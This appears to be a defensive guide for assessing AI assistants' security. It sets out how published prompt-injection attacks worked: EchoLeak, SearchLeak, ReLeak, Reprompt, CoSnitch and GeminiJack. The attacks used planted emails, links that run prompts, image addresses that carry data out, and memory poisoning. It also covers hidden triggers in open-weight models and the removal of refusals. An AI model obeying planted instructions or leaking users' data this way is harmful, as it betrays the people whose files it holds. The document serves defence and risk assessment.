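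There is no such assurance with a server from an unknown developer. Notion tells customers to assume that any outside connection can influence an agent's behaviour, because the names and descriptions of the server's tools enter the conversation and could contain hidden instructions. A developer willing to hide instructions there would probably also be willing to mislabel a tool.

Most false labels are probably honest mistakes. The developers of the reference Postgres server intended it to be read-only and wrote code to make it so. A label can also become outdated, because the operator of a hosted server can change its tools without any action by the customer. GitHub advertises automatic updates as an advantage of its hosted version, and they do deliver security fixes sooner, but a customer who checked the tools in March can't assume that the same tools are running in June.

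A tool can be correctly labeled read-only and still be used to leak data. Notion advises customers to require human confirmation for tools that are not read-only, which is sensible protection against unwanted changes. But a company that followed only this advice would let web search run unconfirmed, and web search was how the client list leaked in Raghuram's demonstration. Notion's separate approval step for links covers that case.

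### Checking the limit, the account and the ways out

An assessor can replace a product's "read-only" label with three facts: who or what enforces the limit, which account the system uses, and which outbound channels remain. Who or what enforces the limit varies a great deal between products.

| Where the limit is | Example | What could let a change through |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to the model | The code freeze at Replit | The model misreads the instruction, or follows someone else's |
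| A label on the tool | readOnlyHint | The label is wrong |
| A check on each request | The reference Postgres server | A request that the check misjudges |
| The choice of tools | GitHub's read-only mode | A remaining tool that can write after all |
| The account's permissions | Supabase's read-only database user | Permissions broader than intended, or a second account within the agent's reach |

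A limit on the account is usually the strongest, because it holds even if an attacker has manipulated the model and the software in between has a flaw. AWS recommends a minimal account because "the database itself enforces the boundary regardless of what SQL reaches it". (SQL is the language of database queries.) To test the limit, an administrator can sign in with the assistant's credentials and try to change a dummy record. Asking the assistant to make the change is a poor test, because it may decline even if its account has permission.

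An assessor should check the account's permissions as well as the read-only setting. Supabase's read-only mode runs queries under a restricted user, but customers who set up the login manually must currently grant it write access to everything available. The restriction then depends on an option in the connection address, and someone who copies the address without that option gets a server that can write. The option's description covers only queries, but the server also has tools that deploy code and pause projects, so an assessor should confirm that these are off too.

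A read-only account can also have access to far too much data, so the assessor has to check what the account can read as well as what it can change. Supabase lets customers restrict the server to a single project, which limits how much data a successful attacker could take.

Suppose the architecture firm from the previous section chooses a read-only version of its assistant, which can't send replies, move meetings, delete mail or edit documents. A planted email can no longer make the assistant wipe a folder of drawings. But of the 16 routes by which an outsider could steal a contract, the read-only version closes only the four that end in a reply. The other 12 use links, images and search queries. To find them, the assessor has to look beyond the list of tools, because the browser that displays the assistant's answer can also send data out.

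The limits on links, images and web search suggested earlier would close those 12 as well, but they would make some work harder. If web search runs in a separate session, for example, an architect has to compare a supplier's public prices with a confidential bid by hand.

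## No plugins: assistants with no added tools

Leaving out plugins reduces risk in several ways. The assistant can't search a customer database that isn't connected to it. The company has fewer suppliers to vet, and no outside supplier can change a tool unnoticed. There is also less code that might contain a flaw like the one in the reference Postgres server. If each of ten plugins has an independent 2% chance of developing a serious flaw in a given year, the chance of at least one such flaw is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

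An assistant with no plugins can still have plenty of tools. The architecture firm in the earlier example had added no plugins, but its assistant came with tools to search mail, search the web and send replies.

### What an assistant can do without plugins

An assistant with no added tools can still have all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content, and an outbound channel. Many assistants include web search, which brings in text from outsiders and can carry data out in its queries. Memory can hold private data, as it did in Paul's test of Claude. Many assistants can also read files that the user uploads, and one that comes with an office suite may have access to the files already stored there.

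The window that displays the answer is easy to overlook because the model doesn't call it as a tool. But the model's text can include formatting codes, which the app turns into headings, links and pictures. An assistant with no tools can therefore leak data through a picture, as Superhuman's mail summaries did. Links can also leak data without a click, because some messaging apps fetch a preview of every link they display.

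A web address can also carry text into an assistant. The address of a search results page usually contains the search words, so people can share a search by sending a link. Many AI assistants accept questions the same way, which lets someone bookmark a question they want to ask every morning. But whoever writes the link also writes the prompt, so another person's text can appear in the box meant for the user's own words.

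### Reprompt

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes how researchers used such a link to take data from Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. The attack needed no plugins or connectors, and the victim didn't have to type anything.

The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot site, and the page ran the prompt contained in the link. Because the victim was already signed in, Copilot could access their past conversations and what it had stored in memory about them. Following the prompt, it put personal details into a web address and fetched that address, which sent the details to the researchers' server. Microsoft's safeguard removed private data from only the first such request. The server replied with further instructions, so the researchers could base each new question on the last answer. This continued even after the victim closed the chat.

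The researchers obtained the target's name, location and details of events mentioned in past chats, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). Varonis adds that an attacker could have asked for a summary of the files the user had opened that day. Inspecting the link would not have revealed everything the attacker wanted, because most of the questions came later from the server.

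Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026, according to the security site BeyondMachines. Windows Central (2026) gives the same patch date, and news coverage from 14 January, such as Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*, confirms it. Later dates on other pages can mislead readers. A repost by the Cloud Security Alliance, Taler (2026), in *Reprompt*, is dated 30 March. Varonis's own account describes the flaw as patched "as of today's date", but the page now carries an update date of 16 June. An assessor who relied on the June date would think the flaw had stayed open five months longer than it did.

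Researchers demonstrated Reprompt, and Malwarebytes' *"Reprompt" attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported no evidence of its use against real victims. Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the enterprise version, although Varonis later found SearchLeak there.

### CoSnitch

In December 2025, before Microsoft had released the Reprompt patch, Varonis reported another one-click attack on the same product. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that a link could normally only fill in Copilot's text box, leaving the user to press Enter. An undocumented setting in the address removed that step. The researchers found the setting by questioning Copilot, which mentioned it while explaining why prompts could not run automatically.

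Microsoft fixed this flaw on 18 August 2026, seven months after it patched Reprompt. Until then, a buyer who concluded from the January patch that links could no longer run prompts in Copilot would have been wrong. Varonis sells data-security products, so it has some interest in making such flaws sound serious, but Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* also rates this one's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

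CoSnitch provides good evidence for leaving plugins out. If the victim had connected Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, an attacker could have made Copilot search those as well. In one test it retrieved an email containing a password. If the victim had connected nothing, the attacker could still have taken the chat history and stored memories, but not the mail. For many people that would have made the theft much less damaging, though it would have helped less if the victim had told the assistant about a medical diagnosis or a plan to dismiss an employee.

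The researchers also found that hidden text on a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's memory. The user only had to ask for a summary of the page. In one example, the planted memory made Copilot describe a known software flaw as harmless. Such a memory survives a password change and stays until the user deletes it, so United Nations University recommends checking the memory settings by hand. Microsoft told customers in its advisory that they need to take no action, but did not say whether the fix removed memories planted earlier.

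Neither Varonis nor Microsoft knows of any real victims, but Copilot's requests to the attacker's server would have looked like its normal requests for web pages. The Microsoft Security Response Center credits two people besides Varonis's researcher, one of them a Microsoft employee. If they found the flaw independently, an attacker could have found it too.

The flaw affected people signed in with personal Microsoft accounts, according to Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*. A company that has bought the enterprise version should therefore check whether staff also use the consumer version at work.

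### Harm through conversation alone

Leaving out plugins does little to reduce the harm that a wrong or dangerous answer can cause. Two legal cases show how serious that harm can be and who may be held responsible for it.

#### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

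British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. The airline argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

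Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the outcome did not depend on that. The decision does not bind other courts and the award was small, but a chatbot that misstates a policy to one customer may well misstate it to thousands.

#### *Raine v. OpenAI*

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a far graver harm, and the court has not yet decided the case. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release by Tech Justice Law Project, which is on the plaintiffs' side, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. Fortune (2025) reported that they also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them.

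OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing that November, the company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said in the filing that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

The number of referrals doesn't settle the dispute, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still give harmful replies in the same conversation. An assessor can use such counts to confirm that a safeguard operated, but not that it protected anyone.

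On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that one court handle Raine and similar cases together before trial. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases in the group, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination lets the court deal with shared questions once and is not a ruling on who is right.

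### How the law treats conversational systems

An important question in all these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, claimants have to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains the Raines' argument that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside these rules. Even if the court agrees, the families could still pursue their negligence claims against OpenAI.

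In 2025 a federal court in Florida let design-defect claims proceed against Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq.

More people are suing over what chatbots say. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI the same month (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

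California also has a law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is an AI. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

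Whether this law applies to a chatbot depends on how people can use it, and lacking plugins does not exempt it. The law excludes bots that companies use only for customer service, so Air Canada's chatbot would probably fall outside a law like this one. The airline was still liable under ordinary negligence rules. Even when no AI-specific law covers a system, an assessor still has to consider what happens when someone acts on a wrong answer.

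### Making an inventory

Before approving an assistant because it has no plugins, an assessor can list:

- its built-in functions, such as memory, web search, file access and running code, with the data that each can reach
- everything its display loads from outside addresses, including pictures and link previews
- everything that can pre-fill a prompt, such as links, QR codes, shared templates and buttons on other websites, and whether the prompt then runs without the user pressing Enter
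- the people who rely on its answers, and what they do with them

The vendor's documentation is a good place to start, but it may be incomplete. CoSnitch depended on a setting that Microsoft had not documented. Simple tests can reveal some of what the documentation leaves out. The assessor can have the assistant display a harmless picture from a server that the company controls, then check whether the server received a request. The assessor can also open a link that contains a harmless question and see whether the question runs automatically. If it doesn't, this shows only that this kind of link is safe, since another setting might behave differently.

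At the architecture firm, the inventory might reveal a fifth way for an outsider's text to reach the assistant, through a link that opens the assistant with a prompt already filled in. With four ways for a contract to get out, that makes 20 routes for stealing one instead of 16. The firm would not need a new defence against theft, because the limits already suggested for its outbound channels would close all 20. Those limits would also block theft through any way in that the assessor has missed.

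The assessor has to talk to the staff to find out who relies on the answers. The partners may think of the assistant as a way to find old drawings, while a junior architect uses it to check fire regulations. The firm should ask again after a major update, because a new model can answer differently even when its tools stay the same. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT too flattering.

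## Enterprise tiers, certificates and privacy settings

Companies that sell AI assistants usually offer an enterprise version alongside the consumer one. The enterprise contract limits what the vendor may do with a customer's data, and administrators get controls that consumers don't. These terms protect against some harms, but buyers often take the word "enterprise" to mean that the product is safe for confidential work. A model on an enterprise plan can still follow an instruction that a stranger has planted in an email.

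### What an enterprise plan changes

OpenAI tells its business customers that by default it does not train its models on their data. Employees can sign in through their company's own login system, so someone who leaves can lose access to the assistant and their email together. Administrators decide which internal sources to connect. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* makes a similar commitment about training for Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Copilot also logs interactions, which a company can audit if something goes wrong.

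Each of these features addresses a specific concern. A drug company that fears its unpublished trial results will turn up in a future model needs a commitment not to train on them. Control over retention matters to a law firm that has promised to delete its clients' files. Without logs, a company may never learn which files an attacker reached, though logs don't prevent attacks by themselves.

Plans with similar names can have different terms. OpenAI gives the training commitment to all its business plans, but it lists control over retention only for ChatGPT Enterprise and its healthcare and education plans, not for ChatGPT Business. An assessor who notes "business version, so we control retention" may therefore be wrong if the company bought ChatGPT Business.

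All these terms bind the vendor, but not a stranger who emails the company's staff. Only technical safeguards protect the model from instructions planted in such an email. Customers sometimes pass on the vendor's assurances as if contractual and technical protections were equally reliable. UW-Stevens Point's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a university help page, tells staff that Microsoft protects against prompt injections, in the same list as the commitments on training and retention. Microsoft can keep a promise not to train on customer data by not doing it, but it has no comparable way to ensure that a language model will recognise every planted instruction.

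### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

In 2025, a customer's plan determined whether OpenAI had to keep conversations the customer had deleted. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for using its articles to train language models. In May, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang of the federal court for the Southern District of New York issued a preservation order in the case, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). Under the order, OpenAI had to keep deleted chats indefinitely instead of erasing them within 30 days, as it normally does.

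The order was dated 13 May and covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt, and the court confirmed at a hearing on 27 May that Enterprise was excluded. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September. For about four and a half months, a manager on the Enterprise plan could get OpenAI to erase a deleted chat about planned redundancies, but a manager on the Team plan could not.

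The Team customers lost control over deletion, which is less serious than a leak. OpenAI stored the data separately and said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it. OpenAI still stores a limited set of the chats from April to September 2025.

Enterprise customers were exempt more because of the court than because of their contract. OpenAI's retention terms for every ChatGPT plan, including Enterprise, allow it to keep deleted conversations when the law requires. Zero data retention, which OpenAI offers to businesses that build on its API, gave customers stronger protection. OpenAI never stores their prompts or the answers, so it had nothing to preserve.

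Whether one order covers a plan is also a poor guide to whether the next one will. That November, OpenAI was fighting a demand in the same lawsuit to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. This time the Team plan, by then renamed ChatGPT Business, was among the plans not affected, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

The preservation order required OpenAI to keep consumers' chats even if they had switched off the use of those chats for training, although OpenAI continued to respect that choice. A "do not train" switch restricts training on the data, but it doesn't stop an app from uploading the data or the vendor from storing it. A programmer who wants source code to stay on a laptop has to find out what the coding assistant sends, for instance by running it on a dummy project and watching the network traffic.

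### Three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers disclosed three demonstration attacks on Microsoft's enterprise assistant. Microsoft has fixed the underlying flaws.

#### EchoLeak, June 2025

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot (CVE-2025-32711). According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), it allowed the first known attack on a major AI application that needed no click from the victim. An attacker sent an employee an email, which the employee did not have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, such as leave of absence, Copilot retrieved the email along with genuine company documents. Following the instructions in the email, Copilot picked out the most sensitive information in its context and put it into the web address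 of a picture. The employee's browser then requested the picture, which sent the information to the attacker.

Microsoft had four defences along this path, and the researchers got past all of them. A filter for planted instructions let the email through because it read like a note to a colleague and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed outside links and pictures from its answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing them. The content security policy blocked pictures from unknown sites but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside content on request. Copilot normally names the messages it uses, but it left this one out because the email contained an instruction to do so.

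Ravia knew of no setting that would have let an administrator prevent the attack. Customers therefore had to wait for Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. A company that had kept its most sensitive files out of Copilot's reach would have had less data at risk.

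*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends several defences, including access control based on provenance, meaning where a piece of text came from. For example, Copilot would be unable to use internal documents while it was processing an outsider's email. This resembles the earlier suggestion from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and has the same advantage, which is that the limit would hold even when the filter missed the email. However, it would hinder ordinary work, because employees often want the assistant to use internal files to answer a client's email.

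#### SearchLeak, June 2026

A year later Varonis disclosed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), an attack on the part of Copilot that searches company data. The victim had to click one link, which led to a genuine Microsoft address. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three weaknesses that together let the data out:

1. The link put the attacker's text into the search box, and Copilot treated it as the user's request. It searched the victim's mailbox and placed what it found in the web address of a picture.
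2. Copilot had a safeguard that turned such pictures into harmless text, but applied it only when the answer was complete. The browser displays an answer as it arrives, so it had already requested the picture.
3. The content security policy would have blocked a request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search fetches pictures from addresses that users supply, so Bing's own servers carried the data to the attacker.

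The attack needed all three, so closing any one would have stopped it. The second and third are old kinds of web flaw unrelated to AI. An assessor who asked only about the model would have missed them, and a conventional web test could have missed the first.

The first was also familiar. Varonis had used the same technique in Reprompt, its attack on the consumer version of Copilot, and the researchers "were surprised to see it working for Enterprise Search" despite the additional guardrails there. Even researchers who knew the consumer flaw well had expected the enterprise version to resist it.

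Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, but it scored only 6.5, or medium, on the standard ten-point severity scale. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes the lower score to the required click. EchoLeak, which required no click, scored 9.3. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported a second score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, but The Next Web checked the entry and found 6.5 there too.

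Requiring one click does little to stop an attacker who can send the link to every employee. Advice to watch for strange websites would not have helped much, since the site was Microsoft's own.

#### ReLeak, December 2026

The team that found EchoLeak also found ReLeak. Cato Networks had bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team, now called Cato AI Labs, published its findings on 3 December 2026 in Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*. The attack began as EchoLeak had, with an unopened email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. The researchers then demonstrated three ways for the data to leave, which Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes:

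- Copilot put the data into a picture's address, and Bing passed it on, much as in SearchLeak but without a click.
- Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it. Microsoft's servers later processed the new file in the background, and the data left with that processing.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data straight to an outside server. The code ran in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no network access.

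*Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Microsoft's documentation had guaranteed that no network traffic could enter or leave such an environment. An assessor who had read the documentation carefully would have ruled out network traffic as a risk. The guarantee was much more specific than the word "enterprise", but it was wrong until Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 September.

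The route through saved documents would have been hard to notice. In Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. The request came from Microsoft's servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' browsers and its own network would not have seen it.

The route through Bing shows the risk of relying on news of a fix. Microsoft had already fixed SearchLeak when Varonis published it in June, yet Cato could still get data out through Bing that summer. Cato reported its three findings between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft closed the Bing route last, on 15 November, at least twelve weeks after Cato reported it.

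Cato's researchers built the ReLeak attacks and told Microsoft about the flaws months before publishing. No one is known to have used ReLeak against real victims, and Cato said in December that it knew of no affected customers. The headline of Fadilpašić's (2026) TechRadar article, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, describes ReLeak as a "campaign" to steal data from victims, which sounds like the work of criminals.

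Antipov also reports that Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Attackers can use agents in the same way, which makes it easier to search a product for flaws. A clean record from when people did all the searching by hand is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be.

At the architecture firm, an assistant that could save documents and run code would have two more ways to send data out. With five ways in and six ways out, an attacker would have 30 routes for stealing a contract. The limits suggested earlier on web search, replies, and links and images in answers would reliably close only 20 of them. To close the other ten, the firm would have to turn off document saving and code execution or get the supplier to block outside requests from them.

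### Why a breach of the enterprise version costs more

Reprompt exposed one consumer's chats and memories, but SearchLeak could reach whatever the victim could open at work. Varonis lists salary information, acquisition plans and unpublished earnings among the files at risk, along with emailed login codes that could let an attacker into other accounts. The enterprise assistant can reach all this because it inherits the employee's permissions, and companies pay for it because of that access.

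An enterprise version's better safeguards may not make up for the greater value of the data it can reach. Suppose the consumer version has a 2% chance of a successful theft each year and can reach data worth $20,000 to its owner, for an expected loss of $400 a year. If the enterprise version halves the chance to 1% but can reach data worth $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000 a year, or 25 times as much.

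For the same confidential data and the same job, the enterprise version is usually a better choice than a consumer account. If employees paste the same million dollars' worth of data into the consumer version, the expected loss is $20,000, twice that of the enterprise version, and the company also gives up the contract terms and the logs. The mistake is to compare only the two versions' safeguards and overlook that the company is about to connect the enterprise version to everything it has. The company can reduce the expected loss by connecting less.

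### Google and Salesforce

Other vendors' business products have had the same weakness. ForcedLeak, the attack through an expired web domain, affected Agentforce, which Salesforce sells only to organisations. Noma Security, which found ForcedLeak, disclosed a flaw called GeminiJack in Google's Gemini Enterprise in December 2025. It let an outsider hide instructions in a shared document, calendar invitation or email. When an employee later ran an ordinary search, the assistant retrieved the instructions, followed them, and put company data into an image's web address. Google has since fixed the flaw.

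These attacks resemble one another because the products do the same job. An enterprise assistant is useful largely because it can read a client's message and the company's files together, and this access gives it two parts of the lethal trifecta. In June 2025, Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* described EchoLeak as an extended form of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

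The published cases can't show which vendor is safest, because the number for each vendor depends on where researchers looked. A small vendor with no published attacks may have excellent defences, or it may never have been seriously tested.

### When a confidentiality label fails

Many companies mark sensitive emails and files with labels such as "Confidential". In Microsoft 365, an administrator can set a data loss prevention policy that keeps Copilot from processing anything with a given label. This is useful because a planted instruction can't make Copilot send a stranger a document that Copilot can't process.

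In early 2026 the control failed for users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, so Copilot Chat could return the contents of confidential emails stored there, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in an advisory on 3 February. By 20 February the fix had reached most of the affected systems. TechInformed noted that Microsoft did not disclose how many customers or emails the fault had affected, or when it began.

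Microsoft told ITPro that nobody had gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see" (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). That is an important limit on the harm, because the emails were the user's own. By the grades of evidence used earlier, the incident is an accident without known harm. But companies use this policy to keep the AI away from material that its user is allowed to read. If an attack like EchoLeak had succeeded during those weeks, the labels might not have protected a confidential email in either folder.

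The policy seems to have worked elsewhere, so an administrator who tested it only on the inbox would have concluded that it was working. After the fix had arrived, Office 365 IT Pros described a simple test. The tester sent a message labelled confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. An assessor can repeat this test with a different invented name in each folder and each type of file, and again after major updates.

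Companies can also protect files without relying on labels alone. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery setting hides a whole SharePoint site from Copilot, which protects a folder of merger documents on that site even if someone forgot to label one of them. The setting doesn't protect mailboxes, because SharePoint is Microsoft's system for shared files.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Vendors often answer security questions by listing standards. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* cites SOC 2 Type 2 and several ISO standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, which covers how an organisation manages information security. Audits against these standards can uncover serious problems, such as former employees who still have access to customer data.

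In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The five categories of criteria are security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, and the company chooses whether to add the others. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

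Suppose a vendor requires that departing staff lose their access within one working day. A SOC 2 auditor might pick 25 people who left during the audit period and check their records. If two of them kept their access for a week, the report lists an exception, even if the overall opinion is favourable. A buyer who sees only the SOC 2 logo on the vendor's website won't know about the exception.

A SOC 2 audit covers the system the company describes and the controls it has put in place. No standard SOC 2 test measures how often a model follows planted instructions. A vendor could choose to include a control for this, such as testing each new release for prompt injection, but the auditor might confirm only that the tests took place. A system can therefore receive a favourable report and still be vulnerable to an attack like EchoLeak.

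The report may also not cover the product being sold. It may cover the vendor's older services but not the new assistant, or the audit period may have ended before the assistant could run code. It may also leave out a supplier that hosts the model. Most SOC 2 reports also list controls that customers have to operate themselves, such as removing former employees' accounts. If a customer doesn't operate these controls, the auditor's conclusions may not hold for them.

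### Questions for the vendor

A vendor can truthfully answer "yes" to "Is it the enterprise version?" without telling the assessor much. The questions below are harder to answer with just the name of a tier or certificate.

| Question | An answer that settles little | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which terms apply to the exact plan we are buying? | "It's our business version." | The plan's own terms on training, retention and logs |
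| What do you still hold after we delete something? | "We delete data within 30 days." | The exceptions, including court orders, and whether zero retention is available |
| Whose text can reach the model without an employee choosing it? | "Only your employees can use the assistant." | A list that includes outside email, invitations, shared files and links, with the settings that exclude each |
| How can data leave, including through requests from your own servers? | "We block external links." | A list that also covers pictures, saved files, running code and search, with the functions we can turn off |
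| If the model obeys a planted instruction, what still protects the data? | "Our filter detects prompt injection." | A limit that works outside the model, such as files it can't open |
| Where do our confidentiality labels take effect? | "The assistant respects your labels." | The folders and file types covered, known gaps, and a test we can run |
| When someone finds a flaw in one of your products, do you check the others? | "We have patched it." | The date of the fix in each product, and whether the channel is still open to other attacks |
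| What did your auditor examine? | "We are SOC 2 certified." | The full report, with the product, period, categories and exceptions |

Some vendors will decline to answer, and others may not know, particularly if they build on another company's model. The fifth question matters most for theft. If the supplier of the architecture firm's assistant can point only to a filter, the firm should assume that a planted email will sometimes get past it. Whichever plan it buys, the firm should then not give the assistant access to the payroll folder or the competition bids.

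## Open weights and running the model yourself

A company that doesn't want to depend on an AI vendor's promises can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. Some assessors see open weights as a sign of safety because the company controls the model and outsiders can examine it. Others see them as a warning and prefer a closed model, which customers can use only through its vendor. Both groups judge the deployment by how the developer released the model, but much of the risk depends on who runs it and what they connect it to.

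### What a company gains

A company that runs a model on its own server can process a confidential document without sending it to an AI vendor. No vendor has a copy that a court could order it to keep, as happened with ChatGPT logs in 2025. But this benefit comes from where the model runs, and many businesses use open-weight models through someone else's cloud service. Their prompts go to an outside company, just as they would with a closed model.

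Airbnb runs customised versions of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Two committees of the US House of Representatives criticised such use in November 2026 but accepted that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when the models run on American servers.

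A vendor also can't change or withdraw a copy that the company has already downloaded. A hospital that has tested a model on 500 discharge letters can keep using that same model, whereas the vendor of a hosted model may replace it. However, the old copy doesn't improve. A model that was free to download can also be hard to replace. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

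Open weights also let outside researchers look at a model's internal workings, repeat each other's tests on an identical copy, and publish results without the developer's permission. This partly makes up for the shortage of published safety tests described earlier. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that these models are cheaper than closed ones and that customers can adapt them.

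### What the weights don't reveal

An open-weight model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read off from them what the model will do with every possible prompt. People sometimes describe these models as "open source", which wrongly suggests that someone can check them line by line, the way a programmer can read source code and find an instruction to delete a file on a certain date.

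Testing can also miss a planted behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular three-word phrase. If testers try a million prompts, each with 1,000 words chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that any prompt contains the phrase is about 1 in 125,000. Real prompts aren't random, but whoever planted the behaviour could choose a phrase that testers would be very unlikely to use.

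A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China similarly finds that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The same is true of closed models, whose customers can't examine the weights at all. Because weights are hard to read, an open model shouldn't be treated as inspected, but that difficulty is no reason to prefer a closed one.

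Developers of open-weight models usually don't publish the training data, so a customer can't check whether someone tampered with it. Whatever the model learned stays in the model when the customer moves it to another computer. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the testers ran the weights locally, so the censorship appeared to be part of the model rather than a filter on DeepSeek's website.

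Anyone who passes a model on can first train away its built-in refusals and rename it. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that an adapted model can end up inside other products without any sign of its origin. A company that buys such a product may not know whose model it is running or who altered it.

### Malicious files that pose as models

Developers share most open-weight models through Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload one. A model arrives as a folder of files, called a repository, which can hold ordinary programs as well as weights. Running one of those programs carries the same risk as running any other program from a stranger.

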